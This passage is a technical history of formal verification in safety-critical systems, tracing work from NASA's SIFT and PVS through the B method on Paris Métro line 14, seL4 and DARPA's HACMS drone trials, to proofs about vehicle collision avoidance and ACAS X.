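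In July 1983 NASA invited about 20 researchers to Atlanta to examine this work. De Millo hosted the meeting and Lipton attended. Four years earlier, they and Perlis had argued that nobody would ever read program proofs closely enough to believe them. Don Good and J Moore, who had built two of the leading verification systems, also attended. NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985) records the panel's consensus that SRI's claims were "strongly misleading".

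The proof established that a SIFT system in a safe state runs its scheduled tasks, gives them correct inputs and masks the errors of faulty computers. It did not cover the removal of faulty computers, the procedure for Byzantine agreement or the synchronisation of the clocks, and it did not show that tasks finish on time. SRI had assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct, and the Pascal it verified was a tidied version of part of the executive, not the code that ran on the machine. Moore and Robert Boyer had tried to verify the machine code that starts each task, but they gave up, partly because the formal description of the processor filled the prover's memory.

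The panel also found mistakes in three of the axioms, the statements that the prover accepted without proof. They were supposed to define ordinary mathematical ideas, such as when two sequences are equal. Such mistakes are dangerous because a prover can derive any conclusion from axioms that contradict each other. The panel needed a day and a half to understand the top-level specification, which was meant to be simple enough to check by reading. While answering the panel's questions afterwards, SRI discovered another gap. The specification put no limits on the timetable, so it implied that SIFT could run all its tasks at once.

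The review supports part of what De Millo and his co-authors had said. A machine had checked the steps, but human readers were needed to find the faults in the statements, and they found them only because NASA had gathered them in a room for two days. Still, while working on the proof, SRI had found four faults in SIFT's design, all in how it tolerated failures in special circumstances. Even knowing the faults, SRI could not think of a test that would have exposed them.

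NASA received the finished SIFT computer for its laboratory, but debugging had used up the effort intended for systematic tests with deliberate faults. SIFT therefore had neither a complete proof nor the tests that would have supplied the figures for its predicted reliability.

### The Reliable Computing Platform and PVS

In 1989 Langley began work on a simpler design, the Reliable Computing Platform. *Formal Design and Verification of a Reliable Computing Platform for Real-Time Control* (Butler, Di Vito and Holloway, 1994) describes how it works. The computers follow a fixed timetable, divided into short frames. In each frame they run their tasks, exchange results, vote and synchronise their clocks. The platform does not identify and remove faulty computers, which was one of the SIFT functions that SRI had not managed to verify.

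The computers vote on the contents of their memories and overwrite their own copies with the majority version. This deals with transient faults, in which radiation or radio interference corrupts the memory of an otherwise sound computer. Butler and his co-authors estimated that such faults are about ten times as common as permanent ones. Their proof shows that voting removes all the effects of a transient fault within a fixed time, whatever it did to the data. Engineers therefore need to measure only how often faults occur, and can skip the long experiments on how each kind of fault spreads.

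The project's central theorem, given in an overview by NASA (1992), is that if a majority of the computers are working in every frame, the computers together produce the same results as a single computer that never fails. The final proof links six models, with that ideal computer at the top. The five below it add, in turn, the copies and their votes, the time messages take, the differences between the clocks, and the way each computer schedules its tasks and protects its memory. *Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures* (Owre, Rushby and colleagues, 1995) reports that the specifications and proof instructions took up 13,559 lines. A workstation needed about four hours to check all 781 proofs, which had taken several person-years to write.

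The theorem does not establish how likely it is that enough computers will be working, which has to be calculated separately. If each computer independently has one chance in 10,000 of failing during a flight, the chance that two or more out of four will fail is about 6 in 100 million, which is 60 times NASA's limit. A system with seven computers can tolerate two failures, and the chance of three or more is about 3.5 in 100 billion, well within the limit. But the calculation leaves out design faults, which would affect every computer at once. Butler and his co-authors assumed that the proof had made these negligible. No feasible amount of testing could confirm that, and the chain of proofs ended at a model of the software on each computer, without extending to the actual code and circuits.

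Langley's team used a prover from SRI called EHDM. In 1991 SRI began to write a successor, PVS, which became one of the most widely used provers for this kind of work. The user directs a PVS proof step by step, and the prover handles routine arithmetic and logic automatically. *Formal Methods for Life-Critical Software* (Butler and Johnson, 1993) demonstrates PVS on an electronic phone book. Butler and Johnson try to prove that adding a number for someone and then deleting that person's entry restores the original book. The proof fails when the person already had a number, because the deletion removes the old number as well. This failure leads them to ask, among other things, whether the book should accept additions only for names not yet in it.

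Provers also exposed mistakes in experts' published mathematics. SIFT's proof had relied on a hand-written argument by Leslie Lamport and Michael Melliar-Smith that the clocks stay synchronised. When Owre's group reproduced it in EHDM, they found flaws in the main proof and in all but one of the lemmas, although the algorithm itself was sound. Another published algorithm, for reaching agreement when some faults are Byzantine and others milder, was wrong. The group's revised version was also wrong, even though they had proved it correct.

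The reason was an axiom about voting, which excluded all values from faulty computers when it should have excluded only values that are recognisably faulty. The proof was valid for a voter that could always identify the failed computers, but nobody can build one. A colleague noticed the problem after a couple of days. The group corrected the algorithm again, and this time also proved that a real voting program satisfied the axioms. This is a good way to catch the kind of mistake the Atlanta panel had found, because no program can satisfy axioms that contradict each other or are impossible to meet.

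NASA and SRI also tried PVS on the AAMP5, a commercial processor with about 500,000 transistors, built for aircraft displays. Its maker, Collins, worried that the design might contain no errors to find. So its engineers planted one in the copy they gave to SRI, and left in another that had escaped their usual checks and reached an early version of the chip. The proofs exposed both, and writing the specification had already revealed two unknown errors. The project took about three person-years, and by 1995 it had verified 11 of the processor's 209 instructions.

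### Métro line 14

Neither SIFT nor the Reliable Computing Platform ever controlled an airliner. Railways put proof into service sooner than aviation did. In 1989 a new system for controlling train speeds began operating on line A of the RER, the Paris region's express railway, after engineers had used Hoare's method to prove safety-critical parts of its code. But they had written the code before the proofs, and railway engineers found the resulting formulas hard to relate to trains. For line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998 with no drivers, the manufacturer Matra used the B method, devised by the French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial. In B, engineers write the specification first and refine it in stages until it becomes code.

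Suppose a train stands in front of 100 numbered sections of track, and the software must calculate how many of them it may enter. In simplified notation, the development might look like this:

```
Abstract machine
   occupied is a set of sections from 1 to 100
   Limit:   choose any n from 0 to 100 such that
            no section from 1 to n is in occupied

Refinement
   occ is an array of 100 true-or-false values
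   link:    occ(s) is true exactly when s is in occupied

Implementation
   n := 0
   while n < 100 and then not occ(n + 1) loop
      n := n + 1
   end loop
   invariant:   no section from 1 to n is in occupied
   decreasing:  100 - n
```

The abstract machine defines a safe answer without specifying how to find one. The refinement replaces the abstract machine's set with an array, which a computer can store, and the link between the set and the array makes it possible to compare the two versions. The implementation uses a loop to find an answer.

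At each stage the B tools generate proof obligations, the formulas that must be true if the new version is faithful to the previous one. For the loop, they are as follows:

- The invariant holds at the start, because when n is 0 there are no sections from 1 to n.
- Each pass preserves it. The loop continues only if occ(n + 1) is false, so by the link section n + 1 is free.
- The loop ends, because 100 − n falls by one on each pass and cannot go below zero.
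- The program never looks for a value outside the array, because n + 1 is at most 100 whenever it reads occ(n + 1).

If the programmer had written occ(n) instead, the second obligation would fail, since nothing would show that section n + 1 is free. The last obligation rules out the kind of exception that made Ada programs hard to verify. When the loop ends, the invariant guarantees that the answer is safe. An answer of 0 would always be safe, so to keep the trains moving, the specification could require the largest safe n.

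According to figures Abrial later published, the safety software for line 14 took 115,000 lines of B, which a translator turned into 86,000 lines of Ada. That is about 20 times the length of the largest verified program in operation in 1987. The tools proved about 92 per cent of the 27,800 proof obligations automatically, and people guided the proofs of the remaining 2,250 or so in a little over seven person-months. Much of the improvement over earlier projects came from B's small steps, which produce many easy formulas instead of a few hard ones.

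Matra did no unit tests, which check each routine separately, on the software it had proved, but it still tested complete functions and ran trains on the line. Patrick Behm and colleagues at Matra reported in 1999 that neither these tests nor the first months of service had revealed an error in the proved software. In 2007 Thierry Lecomte and colleagues at ClearSy, the company that maintains the main B tool, wrote that the line was still running version 1.0 of the software. Nine years without a failure are weak evidence on their own, as Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies, so most of the reason for trusting the software has to come from the proof and the care that went into the specification.

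The proof assumes that the trains brake as well as their makers say and that the signalling equipment locates them correctly. Engineers can measure both, and platform doors keep people off the track. To guard against faults in the compiler and processor, Matra had the computers attach a check code to each safety-critical value. A fault in either would almost certainly produce an invalid code, and the system would then stop the trains. Stopping is safe for a train in a tunnel, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent, and a missile defence that stops during an attack has failed when it was needed.

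B later spread to other driverless lines. *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2023) lists the European railway standard EN 50128 among several standards that highly recommend formal methods for software at the highest safety levels.

### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

In the same month that line 14 opened, NASA launched Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. The technologies it tested included Remote Agent, an artificial intelligence program that could plan and carry out the spacecraft's activities without step-by-step commands from Earth. Remote Agent ran many tasks in parallel, and their steps could interleave in so many ways that the program was very hard to test.

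In 1997 Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix at NASA's Ames Research Center examined the core of the component that executes plans, using SPIN, a model checker by Gerard Holzmann of Bell Labs. Since SPIN could not read the original Lisp code, they wrote a much smaller model of it by hand, with only a few tasks. They checked, for example, whether a task always releases its claims on the spacecraft's equipment before it ends. SPIN found five concurrency errors. The programmers said they would not have found them otherwise, and that one was a major design flaw.

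On 17 May 1999 Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft, some 96 million kilometres from Earth. The next day it failed to switch off the ion engine when the plan required it, and the controllers halted the experiment. Two of its tasks were waiting for each other. In essence, each was running code like this:

```
if nothing has changed since the last check then
   wait for a signal
deal with the change
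signal the other task
```

This usually works, because a task that finds nothing to do sleeps until the other wakes it. But the processor can switch from one task to the other between any two steps:

1. Task A checks and finds that nothing has changed.
2. Before A starts to wait, task B makes a change and sends its signal. Nobody is waiting for it, so the signal has no effect.
3. A starts to wait for a signal that B has already sent.
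4. B finishes its work and waits for a signal from A.

Now neither task can wake the other. The fix is to make the check and the wait a single step that no other task can interrupt. One of the five errors from 1997, which the programmers had corrected, had exactly this form. The deadlock in flight occurred in a different part of Remote Agent, which nobody had model checked. It had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground, because it happens only if task B acts in the brief interval between two consecutive instructions.

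The controllers judged that the deadlock was unlikely to happen again, ran a shorter experiment on 21 May without changing the code, and achieved the remaining objectives. They could do this because the spacecraft was safe while they decided. The episode is good evidence for model checking, which had found this kind of error where testing had not. It also shows that a result for one part of a program is little evidence about the next. Deadlock is a failure of liveness, so a proof that Remote Agent never issues a harmful command would not have ruled it out.

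### Proof as evidence for aircraft

An aircraft maker that wants to use proof has to convince the authorities who certify the aircraft to accept it. They judge software by DO-178, a document that RTCA, an American aviation standards body, writes with its European counterpart. It sets objectives for software development, and the strictest apply to Level A software, whose failure could cause a crash. *NASA Langley's Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods* (Butler, Carreño and colleagues, 2002) recounts that two Langley researchers helped to get formal methods into the 1992 edition, DO-178B, as an alternative way of complying. But DO-178B gave little guidance on how to use them, so a developer had to persuade the authorities in each case that a proof was as good as the test it replaced.

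From 2001 Airbus introduced several formal verification tools into its development of flight software. For some of the A380's most critical programs, it replaced unit tests with proofs in Hoare's style, using a French tool called Caveat. Another French tool, Astrée, does not need the user to write preconditions or postconditions. It calculates ranges that must contain every value a variable can take, and uses them to show that the program never divides by zero, overflows a number or reads outside an array. In 2003 it automatically proved the absence of such errors in the A340's main flight-control program, which had 132,000 lines. This is a much weaker property than correctness, because a program without these errors can still steer the aircraft the wrong way.

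These tools overcame two of the obstacles that IIT Research Institute had reported in 1987. Astrée accounts for the rounding of real numbers. It can also account for the longest time a program will run without a restart, an assumption that Patriot's crews in Saudi Arabia had never seen in writing. To check deadlines, Airbus used aiT, a German tool that calculates an upper limit on how long a piece of machine code can take to run. The reliability of that limit depends on how accurately aiT models the processor.

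In December 2011 RTCA published DO-178C with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. The supplement allows proof to replace many reviews and some tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and the developer must state and justify every assumption. Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests exercise. When a developer relies on proof, DO-333 replaces this measurement with evidence that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing they do not call for.

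The American and European authorities both accept DO-178C and its supplements, under guidance that they last revised in 2017. Under the standard, developers write requirements and trace each piece of code back to them, which is difficult for neural networks and other components that learn from data. The standard does not require manufacturers to use proof, and those that do must still run tests on the type of computer used in the aircraft, because a proof about the code relies on a model of the hardware.

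## Proved operating systems in unmanned vehicles, from 2009

Matra could prove the safety software of line 14 because it wrote that software from scratch for a single job. The makers of an unmanned helicopter want to use cameras, radios and Linux, which come with millions of lines of unproved code. From 2009, instead of proving all that code, they could rely on a proof of the kernel, the core of an operating system, which manages what each program can do with the computer's memory. A correct kernel can keep faults in unproved programs from reaching the helicopter's controls.

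The kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so an error in it can undo every other precaution. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to verify a kernel in the 1970s. They finished about 20 per cent of the proofs, and the simplifications they needed made their kernel roughly ten times slower. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Australian research institute NICTA, reported what they believed was the first complete proof that a general-purpose kernel's code satisfies its specification.

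seL4 is a microkernel, so device drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. It had 8,700 lines of C, about twice as many as the largest verified program in operation in 1987 and a tenth as many as the safety software on line 14. The proof mattered more for what it could do for all the other software on the same computer than for its size.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel at three levels and used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove that each level agrees with the one above it. One job of a kernel is to choose which thread, or running piece of a program, gets the processor next. In simplified form, the three descriptions of that job are:

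```
Abstract specification
   run any thread that is ready, or the idle thread

Executable specification
   for each priority, from highest to lowest
      run the first ready thread in that priority's queue
   if no thread is ready, run the idle thread

C code
   the same search, with the queues as linked lists in memory
```

The abstract specification leaves the choice open. The search in the executable specification always ends with a choice that the abstract one allows, so the executable specification refines the abstract one, as each stage of the B method refines the one before. To prove refinement for the whole kernel, the team first defined which states of the upper version correspond to which states of the lower one. It then proved that whenever the two versions are in corresponding states and the lower one takes a step, the upper one can take a step that restores the correspondence.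 By induction, they correspond after any number of steps.

The queues make the search fast, but they duplicate information that the kernel stores with each thread, so the team had to prove that the two copies agree. In all, the team proved over 150 invariants, which took about 80 per cent of the work of linking the first two levels. The complete proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including the tools it needed.

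In the proof, user programs may change any data they can access, in any way, so the theorem covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones. Whatever these programs do, the kernel never crashes, enters an endless loop, or follows a pointer to the wrong kind of data.

Proving that the C code matched the executable specification exposed 144 defects. Students' use of the kernel and engineers' early work adapting it to another processor had revealed only 16. Many of the 144 were simple slips. For example, the hardware reports the number 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of code checked for zero. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of proof, since the students were using the kernel and not looking for faults. Still, many of the 144 defects could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

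Klein and colleagues conceded that the code may reproduce a mistake in the specification. The abstract specification is easier to review than the code because it is a third of the size when both are written in the same notation, but it still has 4,900 lines.

### What the proofs assume

In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler and the hardware were correct. Its proof did not cover 600 lines of assembly code or the 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Team members later removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors by proving that the machine code matches the C code.

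seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. The start-up code is still outside the proof, as are about 340 lines of assembly on Arm processors, including the code that manages the processor's caches. The argument about how the kernel accesses its own memory depends partly on people having thought of every necessary condition, because the prover does not force them to.

Some devices, such as network cards and cameras, can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that no such device overwrites the kernel, an assumption that is particularly important for vehicles. Engineers can meet it by verifying the device's driver or by adding hardware that limits which memory the device can reach.

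Experience with another verified program suggests that the assumptions are the right place to look for faults. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that researchers found 325 bugs in C compilers by testing them with randomly generated programs. The bugs in CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy had proved correct, were all in a part he had not yet verified or in his model of the hardware.

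### Isolation between two partitions

Suppose one computer on an armed unmanned helicopter runs two partitions, Camera and Control. Camera contains Linux and unproved image software, and Control contains the firing interlock from the first section. The designers allow only one connection between them, a mailbox that Camera can send messages to and Control can read from.

The seL4 team proved three further properties that apply to such an arrangement:

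- Authority confinement: no sequence of actions gives a partition more rights than the designers' policy allows.
- Integrity: a partition can change only the data that the policy lets it change.
- Confidentiality: a partition can learn only what the policy lets it learn. The proof does not cover information that leaks through timing.

Let *c* be the contents of Camera's memory, *m* the mailbox and *k* Control's memory. By integrity, any step by Camera leads from (*c*, *m*, *k*) to some (*c′*, *m′*, *k*). The step may also wake Control if Control is waiting for a message, but this doesn't change *k*. The interlock's two statements, that *fired* implies *authorised* and that *armed* implies *authorised*, depend only on *k*. The induction therefore needs just one new case, a step by Camera, which is trivial to prove and doesn't require examining Linux.

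This is an advance on what a proof could have offered SDI. The theorem covers any program that an enemy who takes over Camera could run there. But it doesn't cover what an enemy does outside the computer, such as putting heaters in decoys, because the kernel has no control there.

Isolation also does not guarantee that messages are correct. If Control accepts steering corrections of up to 10 degrees from Camera, a hostile program in Camera can send 10 degrees every time, and the helicopter will fly in circles even though the two partitions are isolated. Developers still have to design and verify the checks that Control makes on incoming messages.

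Integrity does not ensure that Control runs in time either. A timed response property also requires a suitable schedule and an upper limit on how long each kernel operation takes. Researchers calculated such limits for an early version of seL4. According to the seL4 Summit abstracts (2026), a group at the University of New South Wales is redoing the analysis for a newer version designed for real-time use.

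A real vehicle has many more partitions and connections than this example. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a 2018 article by members of the seL4 team, puts the number of kernel objects and access rights in such a system at tens of thousands. One mistake among them could open a forbidden path. The team's tools generate the list of objects and rights from a diagram of the system, together with a proof that the list matches the diagram. Another program sets them up when the computer starts. The team proved that a detailed model of this program is correct, but did not prove the same of its code.

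### The HACMS trials

From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The air team worked on a small quadcopter, which all its researchers could study freely, and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. The helicopter's mission computer, which communicated with the ground and managed the camera, originally ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. A separate flight computer flew the aircraft.

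DARPA first gave a red team of professional attackers six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the red team compromised the helicopter within an hour and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. The team also took control of the quadcopter in flight.

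In the first of three 18-month phases, the air team rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language that prevents programs from corrupting memory. The team then proved that the quadcopter ignores any command that lacks proper authentication. It also proved a liveness property, that every valid command the quadcopter receives eventually reaches the motor controller. This property sets no deadline for delivery and does not help if an enemy jams the radio.

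The air team added seL4 to the quadcopter in the second phase. Boeing's engineers had begun by running the helicopter's existing mission software on seL4 inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains its own operating system. They then split the software into partitions and rewrote the critical ones. The final helicopter combined parts with very different levels of assurance:

| Part of the helicopter | Evidence for the part itself | Protection if it fails |
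|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Proof that the code meets its specification | None |
| Encryption, ground communication and mission management | Memory safety, from the Ivory language | Isolation from other partitions |
| Geofence, a monitor that keeps the aircraft inside a set area | Proof of correctness | Isolation from other partitions |
| Network software | Careful programming in ordinary C | Isolation, and encryption of the traffic |
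| Camera software and Linux | None, and engineers expected flaws | Isolation in a virtual machine |
| Flight computer's operating system, VxWorks | No formal proof | No contact with the outside except through the mission computer |

After each phase the red team had another six weeks to attack. It failed to break into the quadcopter by radio after the first phase, or into either vehicle after the second. DARPA then gave the team full administrator rights in the Linux partition, as if an attack there had already succeeded. The team could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. In one test it destroyed the quadcopter's camera software in mid-air, but the quadcopter kept flying.

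In February 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while hostile software attacked the mission computer from a maintenance device and the camera. The attack disabled some subsystems but did not affect the flying, and the safety pilot on board never touched the controls. In its final report, the red team judged the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" and found no breach of isolation in the verified components it had assessed.

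A hostile government could spend far longer than six weeks on an attack, but the red team had every document and all the source code, which an enemy might lack. Hackers at the DEF CON conference later attacked the quadcopter and also failed, according to *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, an article for the US Army (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025).

The trials were also necessary because the proofs did not quite cover the system under attack. The seL4 team only recently added virtual processors, which virtual machines need, to its security proofs, in its work on 64-bit Arm chips. In 2018 the version of seL4 that could host virtual machines had a proof that its code met its specification, but the proofs of integrity and confidentiality applied to a version without that feature. The helicopter's mission computer originally had an x86 processor. If Boeing kept it, even the proof that the code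 met its specification did not apply, because that proof was current only for Arm. The evidence that the Linux partition was secure therefore came from the similarity between the versions and from the red team's failure to escape the partition. The argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole vehicle was also informal.

### Authorised commands that are wrong

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any command, including one that destroys it. This is reasonable for a military vehicle, whose commander may need to sacrifice it, but it means the proofs cover where a command came from, not whether the flight plan is sensible or the target is right. If an operator enters the coordinates of a hospital, the verified software will deliver them to the flight computer intact. It will also deliver commands from an enemy who has stolen an operator's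 credentials, a case for which Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward remedy.

The geofence can stop only bad flight plans that leave the permitted area, and people have to draw that area correctly. Isolation would not have saved the British Tornado in 2003 either, because the Patriot crew authorised the shot.

### From HACMS to current vehicles

Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, with help from experts in proof. DARPA's next programmes aimed to make such help less necessary. Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) produced tools for building security into a system's design. PROVERS, which DARPA announced in March 2023 (DARPA, 2023), is meant to let engineers without training in formal methods design software that is easy to prove, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when the software changes. Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for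 Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* describes one PROVERS project, led by Collins Aerospace, that continues the work of HACMS and CASE.

In September 2025 the project reported its first test with a commercial product. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes how Collins ran its RapidEdge software, which coordinates groups of drones, in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission with several drones, but only in a simulation connected to a development board with the same type of chip as the flight hardware. The set-up could use only one processor core, so two of RapidEdge's applications had to run elsewhere.

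Cofer lists a smaller attack surface among the benefits, because the virtual machine had a single external connection. This may help against outside attacks, but a fault in one part of RapidEdge could still spread to the others in the same virtual machine. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that putting a whole system in a virtual machine adds no security by itself and is useful only as preparation for splitting the system up. Collins plans to add a firewall, a monitor and possibly more partitions.

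According to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), the Air Force will apply formal methods to the existing software of a much more prominent aircraft, the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone already in service. The project was announced in June 2025 and will take about 24 months, so it should run until at least mid-2027. The announcement does not mention seL4.

The table shows how far these and other recent projects had progressed. All entries except those for the Reaper and RapidEdge come from the seL4 summit.

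| Project | What its developers report | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Products and systems based on seL4, after ten years of work with it | Fielded systems, not described individually |
| Ethernet driver by Galois and DornerWorks | Proof of an existing driver | Proof for a deployed system |
| SkyOS, from the carmaker NIO | Complete system software for vehicles | Commercial product |
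| RapidEdge | Drone mission completed in simulation | Demonstration |
| Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot | Version modified to use seL4 | Demonstration |
| ARSENAL, for Army ground vehicles | Two early versions of robot software on seL4 | Proof of concept |
| Cyber-Hardened Satellite Software | Tools for moving old flight software onto seL4 in stages | Development |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Two-year project to apply formal methods | Plan |

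No fielded system in the table is identified as an unmanned vehicle. DARPA (2025) writes that tools from HACMS have reached parts of the government and of the defence and commercial industries, but this does not establish that any verified vehicle is in service. Mills and colleagues describe the military's successes with formal methods over the past decade as small in scale and "largely unharnessed".

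The driver proof addresses one of seL4's main assumptions, that devices with direct access to memory behave correctly. Galois proved the driver against a model of the device based on the manufacturer's datasheet. Another speaker at the summit warned that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, and proposed deriving such models from the hardware design. HACMS also assumed that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle's hardware, but an enemy can pick up a small robot like the Throwbot on the battlefield and take it apart.

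Cofer (2026) wrote in *Compositional Reasoning for Defense and Aerospace Systems* that barriers still prevent defence and aerospace companies from adopting formal methods as large technology companies have. Organisers of a panel at the seL4 summit described one barrier as a deadlock in which regulators hesitate to require proof until the tools mature, and companies hesitate to invest in the tools until regulators create a market. Europe may partly test whether rules can break this deadlock. The drafters of a European security standard for operating systems have accepted formal verification as a way to meet some of its requirements, and the law behind the standard, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies in full from December 2027.

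## Proving that moving vehicles keep clear of each other

A proof that vehicles do not collide has to include how they move, which depends on engines, air and gravity as well as software. The seL4 proofs can show that a hostile camera program never alters the memory of a helicopter's control software, but not that the helicopter will avoid a hill.

Engineers call a vehicle under software control a hybrid system because its software makes choices at separate moments, such as whether to brake, while its position and speed change continuously. In 2008 the computer scientist André Platzer published differential dynamic logic, which extends Hoare's kind of reasoning to such systems. Its programs can include ordinary assignments, arbitrary choices between options, and variables that follow differential equations for as long as a stated condition holds. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical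 Systems* (2019) explains that the formula [α]Q means Q is true after every possible run of the program α. P → [α]Q therefore resembles Hoare's triple, with P as the precondition and Q as the postcondition. Because the motion in a run may stop at any moment, Q must hold throughout the motion. The formula ⟨α⟩Q means that at least one run reaches Q, which is useful for liveness. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs in this logic.

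### When a car may accelerate

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used the logic to verify controllers for wheeled robots. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle on a straight road, their simplest model comes down to something like this:

```
repeat any number of times:
   choose any option whose condition is true:
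      brake:          a := -b
      stay stopped:   a := 0     if v = 0
      accelerate:     a := A     if d >= S
   t := 0
   d' = -v,  v' = a,  t' = 1     while v >= 0 and t <= T

S = v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)
```

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the acceleration, and ′ denotes a rate of change. The clock t limits the time between the controller's decisions to at most T seconds. S is the distance the car needs to stop if it accelerates now and cannot brake until the next decision.

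Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), brakes at 5 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s², and its controller updates every half second. S is then 40 + 1.4 × 10.25, or 54.35 metres. This is the sum of the 10.25 metres the car covers in half a second of acceleration, which brings it to 21 m/s, and the 44.1 metres it needs to stop from that speed.

The proof must show that d never falls below zero. As with the firing interlock, this property is too weak to prove by induction on its own, since a car one metre from the obstacle at full speed satisfies it. A stronger invariant, d ≥ v²/2b, works and means that the car can still stop. While the car brakes, d and v²/2b both fall at the rate v, so their difference stays constant and the invariant holds however long the braking lasts. This argument does not require solving the differential equations, which helps with motions that have no simple solution.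 If the car accelerates, the condition d ≥ S guarantees that it can still stop after T seconds, and therefore after any shorter time.

Because the model does not specify when the controller should choose one option over another, one proof covers every controller that accelerates only when d is at least S, whether it was written by a person or learned from data.

If rain reduces the braking to 4 m/s², the controller still calculates with 5, so it accelerates when the car is 54.35 metres from the obstacle. Half a second later the car is 44.1 metres away at 21 m/s and needs 55.1 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h. It should have had about 65.4 metres when it started to accelerate. The proof is still valid, because it covers only cars that can brake at 5 m/s², and this car cannot. A new proof would not help, because b is a symbol in the theorem and can stand for 4 as well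 as 5. Someone has to choose a value of b that the car can achieve on the actual road, and a lower value requires a longer gap. On ice that allows only 1 m/s², the car would need about 231 metres when it started to accelerate.

For moving obstacles, Mitsch and his co-authors add the assumption that an obstacle can move freely but has a maximum speed. The car in the example takes up to 4.7 seconds to stop, so a pedestrian who may walk towards it at 2 m/s adds 9.4 metres to the distance it needs. Even then, the theorem guarantees only what roboticists call passive safety, which means that the car will be stationary if a collision occurs.

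### Comparing ACAS X with proved regions

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor, ACAS X, developed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), takes most of its advice from a table that a computer optimised in advance. The optimisation weighs the risk of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

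Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined the table in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), while the FAA's team was still developing it. The table had about 648.6 billion points, far too many for a direct proof, so they first defined a safe region of positions and speeds for each type of advisory. They proved that a pilot who follows the advisory from anywhere in its region always avoids a near-collision. A computer could then check each point of the table against these regions by simple arithmetic.

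For example, two aircraft may be flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second. One receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If its pilot responds at once with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, as the model assumes, it gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. The aircraft close about 4,440 feet in that time, so the advisory is safe if they start more than about 4,940 feet apart. The theorem also covers pilots who climb harder, since that widens the gap.

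For pilots who take three seconds to respond, the table's advice met the proved safety condition, or no advisory could, at 97.7 per cent of the points. At the other 2.3 per cent, some 15 billion points, the table's advice did not meet the condition although a different advisory would have. These figures are counts of table entries and do not show how often such encounters happen in the air.

In one counterexample, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher. It is descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the pilot's own aircraft climbs at the same rate. If both continue, they pass through the same height after 12 seconds, still 1,840 feet apart horizontally, and then separate safely. The table's advice is not to climb. A pilot who immediately obeys levels off about 155 feet higher, and the other aircraft descends to within 67 feet of that height as the two meet. The main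 cause was the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving.

Many of the counterexamples were less serious, because the model assumed that pilots would follow the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can correct its advice a second later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore defined larger regions and proved that a later correction can still prevent a near-collision from within them. Depending on the assumptions about the pilot, between 32 million and 899 million points failed this more lenient test. At one of them, both aircraft are descending, and the other aircraft is 300 feet above and descending faster. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. By the time a correction takes effect, even the steepest descent ACAS X can request is too slow, but telling the pilot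 at the start not to descend would have prevented the near-collision.

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the table's points, so it can select an advisory in the middle of a cell that it would not select at any corner. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those near the ground. The regions rest on the assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the other aircraft flies in a straight line and the pilot follows the advisory. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb, and 71 people died.

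The developers' own simulations also found a level-off failure of this kind, but the regions do not depend on the table, so engineers can reuse them for every new version. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the original proof took hundreds of hours of human interaction, partly because the form of a region that is easy to prove is not the form that is easy to compute. That paper describes a way to generate the form that is easy to compute automatically, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers the safety proof from one form to the other.

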